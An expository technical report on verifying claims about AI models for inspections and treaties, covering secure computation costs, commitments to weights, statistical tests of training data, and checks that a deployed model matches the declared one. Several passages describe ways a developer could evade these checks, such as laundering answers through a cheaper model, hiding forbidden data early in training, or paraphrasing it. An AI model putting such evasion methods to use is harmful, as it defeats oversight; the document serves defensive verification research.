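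Earlier protocols for fine-tuning, including the one in *SecP-Tuning*, showed the data owner some intermediate results. Xie and colleagues found that these results are enough to copy the adapter. They built a copy from the values passing between layers for just 32 texts, and it agreed with the original on 99.2 percent of test inputs. A copy built from the model's output scores alone agreed on about 94 percent. A protocol for inspections should therefore reveal nothing before the verdict.

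Running a finished model takes far less work than training it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, reports that PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-weight model in MPC, at about five minutes per generated token. Most evaluations still use models no larger than BERT. Under homomorphic encryption, Fan and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on a 128-token text in 366 seconds on one H100. Two months later, You and colleagues reported 94.5 seconds for a model of the same size, or 25.3 seconds on eight H100s.

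MPC can also be faster than zero-knowledge proofs. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that running Llama 2 7B once in a two-party protocol was about 15 times as fast as producing a zero-knowledge proof of the same calculation. Their protocol assumes the weights are public, so the gap would be smaller for a model with secret weights.

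### The traffic for a model like Llama 3.1 405B

Each of Llama's 126 layers has about 3.2 billion weights. If the weights are secret, each side has to send its share of the masked weights (the weights minus the random numbers in the triples). At eight bytes per number, each side sends 26 gigabytes for one layer. The two sides can reuse the masked weights for later texts, as long as they mask each text with fresh random numbers.

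Activation functions and attention add more. Every token produces 53,248 activation values in each layer. Each of the 128 attention heads also calculates a score for the token's relation to itself and to every earlier token. Xie and colleagues' measurements work out at very roughly a kilobyte of traffic for each activation value or attention score, which gives these totals for one layer:

| Traffic per side | Text of 128 tokens | Text of 2,048 tokens |
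|---|---|---|
| Masked weights, sent once | 26 GB | 26 GB |
| Other masked numbers for matrix products | 0.1 GB | 4 GB |
| Activation function | 7 GB | 110 GB |
| Attention scores | 1 GB | 270 GB |
| Total | 34 GB | 410 GB |

Replaying the whole run is infeasible. With texts of 2,048 tokens, all 126 layers together require sending about 24 gigabytes per token in each direction, excluding the masked weights. For 15.6 trillion tokens, that is 3.7×10^23 bytes each way, which would take a link of 400 gigabits per second more than 230,000 years. With one such link for each of Meta's 16,384 GPUs, it would still take 14 years for the forward passes alone. A single segment of 100 updates at Llama's largest batch size would take one link 24 years.

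The replay wouldn't match the committed checkpoints anyway. MPC, like most zero-knowledge proofs, works with whole numbers on a fixed scale, so it doesn't reproduce the chips' rounding. Rounding in fast protocols also occasionally produces a wildly wrong number. Xie and colleagues' protocol detects the training steps ruined by these errors and skips them without revealing which ones. It skipped about a tenth of the steps with short texts and half with the longest. Skipping steps hardly affected the adapter's accuracy, but it would make comparing hashes useless.

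Homomorphic encryption needs far less traffic but far more computing. At Meta's training speed, an H100 would process 128 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model in about 5 milliseconds. The 94.5 seconds reported by You and colleagues is about 18,000 times as long. If training had the same overhead, replaying the run on Meta's chips would take more than 3,000 years.

A short secret test, such as running the 405B model on 100 texts of 128 tokens, would take about 100 terabytes of MPC traffic in each direction. A 400-gigabit link could carry that in 35 minutes, and the 3-gigabit network in Xie and colleagues' tests would need about three days. Protection against cheating would increase these figures, probably at least doubling them. The calculations would take time too. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) points out that the matrix units in GPUs don't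 speed up multiplication of 32-bit or 64-bit whole numbers, which MPC usually relies on.

Protocols that exchange fewer messages during the calculation need more material from the dealer beforehand. Xue and colleagues put the amount at 256 gigabytes per query for Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 405B has about 19 times as many activation values per token, so each text might need 5 terabytes, and 100 texts might need 500 terabytes. This is expensive but possible for a check that happens a few times a year. If the time under homomorphic encryption grows in proportion to the number of weights, each text would take about 80 minutes on an H100. The calculation would probably need several H100s, since the model wouldn't fit on one.

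Checks that mostly add numbers have almost no overhead. Suppose three developers have agreed on a joint cap on their computing, but none wants the others to see its total. Each splits its total into three shares, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the shares it holds, and a single comparison with the cap shows whether the group is within it. The same approach could search one committed batch for passages on an inspector's secret list. When only the developer has information to protect, a zero-knowledge proof is usually better because the inspector doesn't have to stay connected throughout.

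### Making sure the inputs are the real ones

MPC with malicious security guarantees a correct calculation on whatever the parties put in. A developer could put in the weights of a weaker model and get a correctly calculated low score, or one of the three companies could put in half its real total. The protocol therefore has to check every input against a commitment made earlier.

Calculating the hash of the shared weights inside the protocol and comparing it with the published one is slow, because hash functions consist largely of the bit operations that MPC is least efficient at. When Lycklama and colleagues trained their 3.9-million-weight image classifier, one pass through the data took 15 hours, and checking the inputs and committing to the result by hashing added 9.8 hours. Instead of hashing, committing to each number separately, using commitments that can be added together, added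 eight days. Their own method, Arc, added 4.1 minutes.

Arc treats the secret numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose a developer has committed to a model with just two weights, 7 and 5, which stand for

g(β) = 7β + 5β²

After the developer enters the weights into the protocol as shares, the parties pick a random β, say 3. If the weights are the committed ones, g(3) = 21 + 45 = 66. Each party can compute its part from its own shares, because this takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers. With the shares used earlier, one party gets 57 and the other 9, which add up to 66. The developer then proves that the committed polynomial also equals 66 at β = 3. If it had entered 7 and 6 instead, the parties would have got 75.

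Arc picks β from more than 10^75 numbers, so a substitution would almost certainly fail, for the same reason that a false equation does in a zero-knowledge proof. The parties also add a random number to the result before revealing it, because even the 66 would give away a little about the weights.

For a model with 85 million weights, these checks take up to a few minutes each time someone runs the model. At that rate, checking a model with 405 billion weights would take weeks per run, unless the parties spread the work over many machines. Converting numbers from the format that suits training to the one that suits commitments takes up much of the time.

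The SHA-256 hash in an ordinary training transcript isn't a commitment of this kind, so the developer should publish both the hash and such a commitment when the run ends, along with evidence that they refer to the same weights. Neither shows that the weights came from the declared training. The inspector still needs recomputation or attestation for that.

Pal and colleagues suggest a way to catch a substituted model with less overhead. The inspector hides a few extra tokens at random positions in its private text and checks how the model responds to them against stored answers. A single step of fine-tuning changed the response by far more than rounding did. The method needs a trusted party to calculate the right answers beforehand. For a secret model, a neutral facility could do that once, when it checks the training run.

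### Audits that others can check

Arc is a system for auditing a model after its release. Each prediction comes with a receipt that contains commitments to the training data, the model, the input and the prediction itself. If someone later disputes a prediction, the parties enter their data again, the protocol checks it against the receipt, and an agreed audit program runs on secret shares of the data. One such program outputs a single yes or no for whether the prediction would stay the same if the input changed slightly. Others estimate which training examples, or which company's data, influenced the prediction most.

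A party that expects a bad result may try to sabotage the audit. Arc first runs a fast protocol that stops if anyone cheats. If it stops, the parties run a slower one that identifies who cheated, and the commitments prevent anyone from changing their data between the two runs.

Other states may want evidence too, since each side could accuse the other of breaking off the check. In a publicly auditable protocol, the parties publish enough commitments and proofs for an outsider to verify the result. Lycklama and colleagues considered a narrower guarantee, that everyone, not only the computing parties, could learn who had sabotaged an audit. They left it out because the known protocols make the computation prohibitively slow. For a treaty, it may be more practical to add a third computing party from a neutral state and have all three sign the result. An outsider who trusts any one of them can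 then rely on the signatures.

### Combining MPC with protected hardware

Protected hardware can replace the dealer. In Xue and colleagues' design, a small protected module beside each side's GPU creates triples locally, so nobody has to send them over the network. The modules also check the GPU's results before releasing anything. When BERT-Base processes one text, the design would cut the material sent beforehand from 37.6 gigabytes to less than one megabyte and the time from 43.9 seconds to 3.8. These times come from a performance model rather than measurements on a working chip.

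This saving requires trusting the hardware again. The modules have access to the secret inputs, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks, which are the main worry when one module is in the developer's own building. MPC could also be combined with trusted hardware by running an ordinary MPC protocol between enclaves from two different chip makers, each holding only one share of every secret. An attacker who broke into one enclave would find only random-looking numbers, which avoids the main drawback of the separate audits that Schnabl and colleagues suggest.

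In practice, keeping both sides' information secret currently relies on hardware. Harack describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration depended on chips that support secret computation, and Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today.

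## Testing claims about training data

A published commitment to a dataset doesn't show what the model trained on, because the developer can train on different or additional text. An inspector who repeats segments of the run can check the data for only those segments, and a zero-knowledge proof of every update takes far too much computation for a large run. A model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it, so statistical tests of its predictions provide evidence with less computation.

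### Testing checkpoints against the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the fact that this effect is strongest just after the model has seen the text. For a passage d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the held-out text comes from the same dataset but stays out of training. Suppose that over one segment of the run the average held-out loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18, while the loss on a difficult passage falls from 3.50 to 3.40. The passage's memorisation rises from −0.30 to −0.22. That rise of 0.08 suggests that the passage was in the segment, even though the model still finds it harder than average.

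The full check goes like this:

1. The inspector hashes the declared dataset, together with a short number that the developer chose, to get a random seed. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the data and which text to hold out.
2. The inspector confirms that the first checkpoint matches the seed and that the last one is the declared model.
3. For every segment, the inspector samples 1 percent of the declared passages and measures how much their memorisation rose.
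4. To test the order, the inspector counts how many of these rises exceed the median rise for passages from the whole run. If the segment's declared data is wrong, each passage has a 50 percent chance of exceeding it. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of getting so many by luck is about 1 in 25,000.
5. To test for skipped data, the inspector compares the passages with the held-out text, as described below.
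6. The inspector flags any segment that fails these tests, or in which the weights moved unusually far, and retrains it along with a few segments picked at random.

The seed in step 1 prevents a forgery in which a developer who knows the current weights designs or rearranges a batch to push them towards a model of its choice. If the data order depends on a hash of all the data, changing one character reshuffles everything, so the developer can't know what the weights will be when training reaches a designed batch.

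For step 5, take the rise that only 10 percent of held-out passages fall below. Passages that the model trained on should rarely fall below it. The statistic is

λ = share of declared passages below that level / share of held-out passages below it

If 0.3 percent of the declared passages fall below the threshold, λ is 0.03, and the developer skipped at most about 3 percent of the declared passages. If the developer had skipped half, those passages would behave like held-out text, 10 percent of which falls below the threshold. At least 5 percent of the declared passages would then fall below it, and λ would be at least 0.5. A high λ doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the inspector retrains the segment to find out.

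Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints, and on published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. Calculating the losses took 1.3 percent as much computation as training, not counting retraining.

| Manipulation | Smallest amount tested | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping declared data | 5% of a segment | λ |
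| Adding undeclared data | About 3% of one segment | Retraining |
| Training in a different order | The whole run | Memorisation peaks in the wrong places |
| Joining two separate runs | – | A jump in the weights, and no trace of earlier segments |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | – | No rise in memorisation |

The effect was clearer in larger models. In the 1-billion-weight model it showed up in a sample of only 0.1 percent of the data, and λ still gave a useful limit when checkpoints were 5,000 updates apart. In the smallest model, λ was too loose to be useful and the effect faded near the end of training.

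### The additions that escape

Memorisation tests can't reveal undeclared data, because the inspector doesn't know which passages to test. The remaining clue is that training on extra data changes the weights more. A developer can hide this by skipping some of the declared data, or perhaps by temporarily lowering the learning rate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest amounts of data added to a few segments of the run, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. In their GPT-2 run, 5 percent of a segment was 25 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books.

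*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) detects added data more reliably by recording every update. Its software hashes each batch and fingerprints the weights before and after it by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors. It then replays a random 1 percent of the updates. On language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected data that the developer had swapped, added or removed, while the memorisation test often missed additions. The software slowed multi-GPU training by at most 19 percent.

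This check samples updates at random, so it will usually miss a single altered one. The software also runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the behaviour of a deliberately scrambled program inside the software. That may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, but a rival government would want the replays to run in a neutral facility or on attested hardware.

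### Testing the finished model

Sometimes the inspector has no transcript and can only query the finished model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the basic task of using a model's outputs to decide whether a given record was in its training data. In the simplest test, the inspector concludes that the record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

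A test of whether a document was in the training data can be evaluated by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of training documents that it correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of other documents that it wrongly identifies as training documents. The test flags documents that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Researchers often summarise this trade-off as the AUC, the probability that a random training document scores higher than a random outside document. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

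Membership inference works poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five membership inference tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Apart from computer code, no type of text gave an AUC above 0.6. They give two main reasons. Developers train on enormous datasets and usually show the model each text about once, so it memorises little. Documents inside and outside the training data also overlap. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia pages kept out of training also appeared in the training data.

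A stronger test compares the model with reference models trained in the same way, some with the document and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, to find out whether earlier results were poor because the tests were weak. Under realistic conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Results improved when a model was trained on the same data twice. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each test, and no inspector could afford to train that many copies of a frontier model.

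Results from 2026 are similar. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 detection methods on the open OLMo 2 models, which range from 1 to 32 billion weights. Two methods tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size after ordinary file compression. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion weights and then levelled off. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

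*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment on detecting whether a model was trained on a given document. The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training in the original order, but replaced parts of the data with thousands of new documents. They chose each new document by coin flip from a pair of similar ones and held out the other. They could then compare their model with the released one, which was trained on the same data except for the replaced parts. Even with this ideal reference, a test with a false positive rate of 1 percent identified only 3.8 percent of the documents that appeared once in their model's training data.

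A test that flags about 4 percent of the documents a model was trained on, and about 1 percent of those it wasn't, is of little use for screening. If an inspector tested 100,000 documents, of which the developer had trained on 200, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000. The test works much better on repeated documents, and it detected 79 percent of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times. It also works better on short, formulaic texts. With a threshold set separately for each type of text, it detected 52 percent of posts from a question-and-answer site.

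### Why a positive result may prove nothing

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that stronger tests alone would not solve the problem. Knowing a test's false positive rate for a document requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had been trained without that document. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to retrain the model, so they have to estimate the rate from other documents.

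Documents written after the model's training ended can serve as the comparison set, but they differ from the training documents in topic and wording, so a test may be detecting their age rather than their absence from the training data. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched comparison documents can shift the AUC by as much as 0.42. Documents from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but using them limits the test to a narrow window, and the developer may have collected that source long before the cutoff.

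An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues answer with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because publishing them led to reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles that it did train on. Rezaei and Liu (2022) argue in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that an accused developer could discredit a test's result in court, because tests often flag documents that merely resemble a training document.

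The argument is convincing for lawsuits, but an inspector with the developer's cooperation is in a better position. If the disputed data was used in a late stage of training, a neutral facility could repeat that stage without it. For OLMo 2 1B, the late stage used 50 billion tokens, about 1.2 percent of the total. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a reference model trained on the same data in another order gave an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.767 for the ideal reference. The test is still weak for a single document, and the facility would have to repeat most of the run to test data used early in training.

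### Pooling many documents

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester combines weak evidence from many documents. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5 percent false positive rate. They needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published checkpoint as the reference.

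The pairs must be closely matched, because a larger collection doesn't cancel out a bias that all its documents share. In the same experiment, the model's predictions also improved on scientific papers it had never seen, because it had trained on similar ones. That improvement was almost twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. A test that compared the unseen papers with news articles would have wrongly identified the papers as training data.

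An inspector who wants to check that a developer used a required collection can avoid this problem by choosing its documents at random. The inspector writes pairs of similar documents, flips a coin to decide which document in each pair to give the developer, and keeps the other secret. If the model never trained on the collection, it is equally likely to favour either document in a pair. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the inserted document showed the larger gain in 85 percent of pairs. The probability of getting at least 17 of 20 pairs right by chance is 0.13 percent.

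### Planting random strings

Zhang and colleagues propose a similar remedy for data owners. The owner picks a string at random from a list of N candidates and hides it in a document before publishing it. After training, the owner ranks all N candidates by the model's loss. If the model never saw the string, every rank is equally likely, so

probability of ranking among the best k by luck ≤ k / N

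This holds regardless of what else is in the training data, and it requires no retraining. The string must be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

Suppose a rule requires a developer to train on a collection of safety examples. The inspector makes five lists of 1,000 random strings, picks one string from each list and puts each of the five into several examples. The inspector keeps the other strings secret until the developer has committed to the final weights. The two sides have agreed that a string counts as recognised if it ranks among the best 10 of its list, which has a 1 percent chance of happening by luck. The results might be:

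| String | Rank out of 1,000 | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 212 | No |
| 3 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | 641 | No |

The probability of recognising at least three of five by luck is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. The two missed strings don't weaken this conclusion, though if the developer had recognised none, the inspector couldn't tell whether it had ignored the collection or whether the strings had simply left too faint a trace. Repeating each string in more examples makes that less likely.

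The result proves only that the model trained on the strings, which is less than the rule requires. Random characters are easy to find, so a developer could train on the five strings and throw away the examples. The inspector could make that harder by hiding the random choice in ordinary details, such as the names and street numbers in each example. A watermark spreads the random choice over the whole text by slightly favouring some words according to a secret key. Zhang and colleagues report that such a watermark can be detectable after training even if only 5 percent of the training text carries it.

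*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) reports that the reliability of tests for protected images and video in training data changes sharply when few items are marked or when someone later adapts the model. Tests that look reliable for one data owner can also produce false claims when many owners test the same model. If 1,000 owners each test an innocent developer's model and accept a 1 percent false positive rate, about ten will wrongly accuse the developer.

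### Testing the order of the data

If a developer shuffled its training data, an inspector can use the random order for a test and doesn't have to plant anything in the data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, designed for a company that suspects someone of using its model without permission. The test relies on the fact that models memorize later training text better than earlier text. The company takes a random sample of its training passages, measures how well the suspect model predicts each one, and correlates the results with the order in which its own model was trained on them. If the suspect model was developed independently of that training run, the expected correlation is zero, whatever the data contains.

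The correlation is usually small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes up for that. For a correlation r over n passages, the strength of the evidence is roughly r × √n. If r is 0.01, 10,000 passages give a strength of 1, which chance alone would exceed about 16 percent of the time. A million passages give a strength of 10, which chance alone would exceed with a probability of about 10^−23.

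Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo. For all but six, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most 1 in 100 million. They also found that one widely used Pythia model was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset from the one given in its documentation. An inspector would want to catch a false statement like this, although this one was probably a mistake.

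For an inspection, the developer must commit to the order of the training data before training. Otherwise it could sort any dataset by the finished model's loss and present the result as the training order. The seed in Choi and colleagues' method would prevent this by making the order depend on the data. A pass is good evidence that the model came from the declared run, but it doesn't rule out additional data. The developer doesn't have to reveal the whole dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a third party could run the test on a part the developer is willing to disclose, such as the order of its Wikipedia articles.

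### Proving that the developer left something out

Showing that a model was not trained on a particular dataset requires evidence about everything that went into the model, whereas one clear trace of the dataset is enough to show that it was. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists showing that a dataset was not used as an unsolved problem.

In the direct approach, a program searches the whole committed dataset for X, and the inspector then confirms that the developer trained on nothing else. The search takes time but is straightforward, and Liu and Sharma's records let an inspector look up whether any given fragment was in a batch. Ruling out training on other data is harder, because a forbidden document may fit into a single update.

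Tests on the finished model don't fill this gap, because a negative result is weak evidence when the test misses most of the documents used in training. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer trained on a certain document. Banaei and colleagues' test has a true positive rate of 3.8 percent, so a negative result would lower that estimate only to 49 percent. If a developer who used the document would have trained on it eight times, a negative result would lower the estimate to about 17 percent.

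When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents in the first 4,000 updates of a training stage, at most 21 percent of the effect remained at the end. A developer could therefore hide forbidden data by using it early, or by training the finished model to predict those documents badly. Planting strings in the data doesn't help much, because a developer who expects them can delete anything that looks random and keep the rest.

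Paraphrases are even harder to detect. Duan and colleagues changed a tiny fraction of the words in training documents. The tests then classified the altered versions as not in the training data, often more confidently than they did for documents that were actually absent from it. If a developer trains on a paraphrase, a test that uses the original could fail in the same way.

Synthetic data makes it unclear what it means to claim that a model wasn't trained on a document. Suppose a developer uses another model to generate 10,000 exercises from a forbidden chemistry manual, then trains on the exercises. The developer can truthfully say that the manual isn't in its dataset. The finished model may predict the manual's text a little better than expected, but it might also do so if it had been trained on lawful textbooks on the same subject.

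A claim about training data should require a source for all model-written text. The inspector could then examine the prompts that produced that text, provided the developer committed to them. If a rule is meant to keep a model from knowing how to do something, testing for that ability may be more useful than searching the training data for instructions.

### Running the tests without sharing the data

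Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see the data, weights and code. To avoid that, they suggest handing over only hashes and running the tests on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, in other words a neutral facility. The other tests need less from the developer, so they have more options:

| Test | Inspector supplies | Developer supplies | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
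| Checkpoint tests | Random choice of passages and segments | Data, code and all checkpoints | Neutral facility |
| Paired documents | Both documents in each pair | Final weights and a reference checkpoint | Neutral facility, or MPC for a few short texts |
| Planted strings | The strings and their lists | Final weights | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Data order | Random choice of passages | Those passages, their committed positions and the weights | Neutral facility |
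| Search for forbidden text | The forbidden collection | The whole committed dataset | Neutral facility |

The planted-string test suits a zero-knowledge proof because the inspector can reveal the lists once the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves how many strings the model recognised, without revealing any losses. If each string has 20 tokens, the five lists contain 100,000 tokens. At the speed estimated earlier for Liang and colleagues' method, the proof would take about nine days on one A100 for a model with 405 billion weights. A proof for an order test on 5 million sampled tokens, the number Kuditipudi and colleagues used for OLMo, would take more than a year on the same chip.

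*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a more general system. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later choose a function, such as a search for a certain passage, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it is correct. This would work well for claims that certain data was excluded, but the proof of training is practical only for small models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* mentions protocols that certify statistical properties of the whole dataset without revealing any examples. They could show what share of the data is code, for instance, but not that a particular document is absent.

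If the forbidden collection is itself dangerous, the inspector can't reveal it even afterwards, so both sides have to bring their files to the facility, and the program releases only the result.

The developer and the inspector should set the threshold together. In a test for required data, a strict threshold makes honest developers fail, and a lenient one lets dishonest developers pass. In a test for forbidden data, the developer would want a match to require very strong evidence, while the inspector would want weaker evidence to be enough. For planted strings and coin flips, the two sides can calculate the probability of a lucky result in advance and write the threshold into the checking program. For paired documents, they also have to agree on how strong a trace to expect, which they can best estimate with a trial on a smaller model with known data.

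Thresholds for the checkpoint tests are less settled. Choi and colleagues do not specify how far the weights may move before a segment counts as suspicious, but suggest that the threshold should depend on how much retraining the inspector can do.

The number of tests also has to be fixed beforehand. If an inspector runs 100 independent tests for forbidden data, each with a 1 percent false positive rate, an honest developer has a 63 percent chance of failing at least one. Lowering the rate to 0.01 percent per test reduces that chance to 1 percent, but each test then misses more real violations. Banaei and colleagues' test for a single document caught 3.8 percent of violations at a 1 percent false positive rate, but only 0.19 percent at a 0.1 percent rate.

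## Checking that the model in use is the declared one

A developer can pass every check on its training run and then deploy a different model. Suppose an inspector has confirmed that training the model with weights hash W stayed under a compute cap. If the company's chatbot runs another model, trained for longer at another site, the cap has not limited the model that customers use. Safety testing has the same gap, since an evaluator may test a cautious version of a model while the public gets a less cautious one.

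Money is another motive. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to spend less on each answer: using a smaller model at busy times, rounding the weights more coarsely, skipping layers, ignoring earlier parts of a conversation or reusing an answer to a similar question. Customers can't reliably detect any of this from the text. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) mentions the opposite case, in which a company gets better results by using a more expensive model than the one it declared.

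### Comparing hashes

The simplest check is to hash the weights on a serving machine and compare the result with W. An honest company will often fail this check, because companies round weights to save memory. For example, storing each number in Llama 3.1 405B in one byte instead of two reduces the model to 405 gigabytes but changes its hash. The two sides can fix this by running an agreed conversion program on the original weights in a neutral facility and recording the new hash. They should also record any adapter or hidden instructions that the service adds, since these can change the model's behaviour without changing the main file.

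A matching hash shows that the right file is on the machine, but the machine could still be using a different model to answer customers. Attestation can show that the machine answers with the right file if the enclave is secure. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) describes a way to do this with proofs. The developer proves that a model with committed weights achieved a certain test score, and users can later challenge the service to show that an answer came from the same weights.

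### Recomputing answers

An inspector can also sample real answers and rerun them on the declared model. MIRI plans to use this method to check that a data centre runs only approved models. If the developer swaps the model for 1 percent of requests, a random sample of about 300 answers has a 95 percent chance of including at least one from a swapped model. As with training segments, the inspector picks the answers from a committed record, and a neutral facility reruns them if the weights are secret.

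Requiring a rerun to reproduce the text exactly is too strict. A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the rerun needs the same random seed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers even without random picks.

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.500 and "dog" 0.300, and the seed produces a random number between 0 and 1. The model writes "cat" if the number is below 0.500 and "dog" if it is between 0.500 and 0.800. If the number is 0.620, a small rounding difference doesn't change the word. If it is 0.5001, the model writes "dog", but a rerun that gives "cat" a probability of 0.501 will write "cat".

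The inspector feeds the finished answer to the declared model and counts the positions where the model would have picked a different token. Suppose 1 percent of positions differ when the declared model produced the answer, and 5 percent when a cheaper model did. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 10 mismatches versus 50. If the inspector rejects answers with more than 25 mismatches, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 1 in 10,000 in either case, provided the mismatches are independent. *DiFR* (2025) tested this approach and distinguished a model with weights rounded to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

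### Fingerprints of activations

Two models can produce the same word through quite different calculations, so telling them apart takes less text if you compare their activations (the numbers that pass between layers) instead of their words. But activations take a lot of space to store. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the final layer's activations for 32 tokens fill 262 kilobytes.

*TOPLOC* (2025) reduces this to 258 bytes. It keeps the 128 largest values for each group of 32 tokens and stores them in the coefficients of a polynomial. The inspector reruns the text and checks whether the largest values appear in the same places with nearly the same size. A version of *DiFR* also compresses activations, by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix, and needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit model.

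A fingerprint alone leaves a loophole that Song calls laundering. The developer lets a model that is cheaper to run write the answer, then feeds the text to the declared model, which needs less computation to process the text than to write it. The activations then come from the declared model, although that model might never have chosen those words. The inspector should therefore check the token choices too.

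Song notes that these methods work only for someone who has the weights, the full text and the seed. A customer of a closed service has none of them, and an inspector gets them only if both sides have agreed on a facility.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The commitment doesn't reveal the weights, and anyone can check the proof without having them.

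Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active on each token. All the proving ran on one H100 with 24 processor cores. The table combines figures from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

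| Step | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
| Proving a single request | 17 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 s on 24 processor threads, 21 s on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

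FlashProve takes about 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens at its best rate, compared with 14.3 hours for the only earlier proof for this model, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Much of the speed comes from proving only the active weights and from waiting until an answer is finished, so that the prover can process all the answer's tokens in parallel.

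Proving an answer takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, so no company would prove every answer. But an occasional inspection would need little computing time. Proving the 300 random answers from the earlier example would take less than an hour on one H100, and checking the proofs would take about an hour and a half on a 24-thread processor.

The main obstacle is request length. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, while a coding assistant may process many thousands before writing any code. An inspector who sampled only short requests would leave the developer free to swap the model for long ones.

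The proof also covers a whole-number version of the model. Song argues that this version drifts from the floating-point model that a company serves, especially on long texts and when two tokens are almost equally likely. An honest provider could then be unable to prove a genuine answer. The failure would also reveal information about the hidden calculations, because whether the two versions disagree depends on them.

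Anthropic's team took unusual care to guard against errors in the code. Such errors matter here because a public version of an earlier system, zkLLM, accepted proofs for altered weights. The team wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that it accepts only valid statements. The fast checker agreed with it on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and Сизов reports no plans to deploy it there or at any other lab.

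### What the overhead is measured against

Anthropic's prover ran a four-bit version of Maverick on one H100. Anthropic compared it with an eight-bit version running on eight H100s under vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Constantin and Razzaq present the result as a multiple of the GPU time needed to run the model normally. Song describes the baseline as prefill, in which the model reads a text in a single pass.

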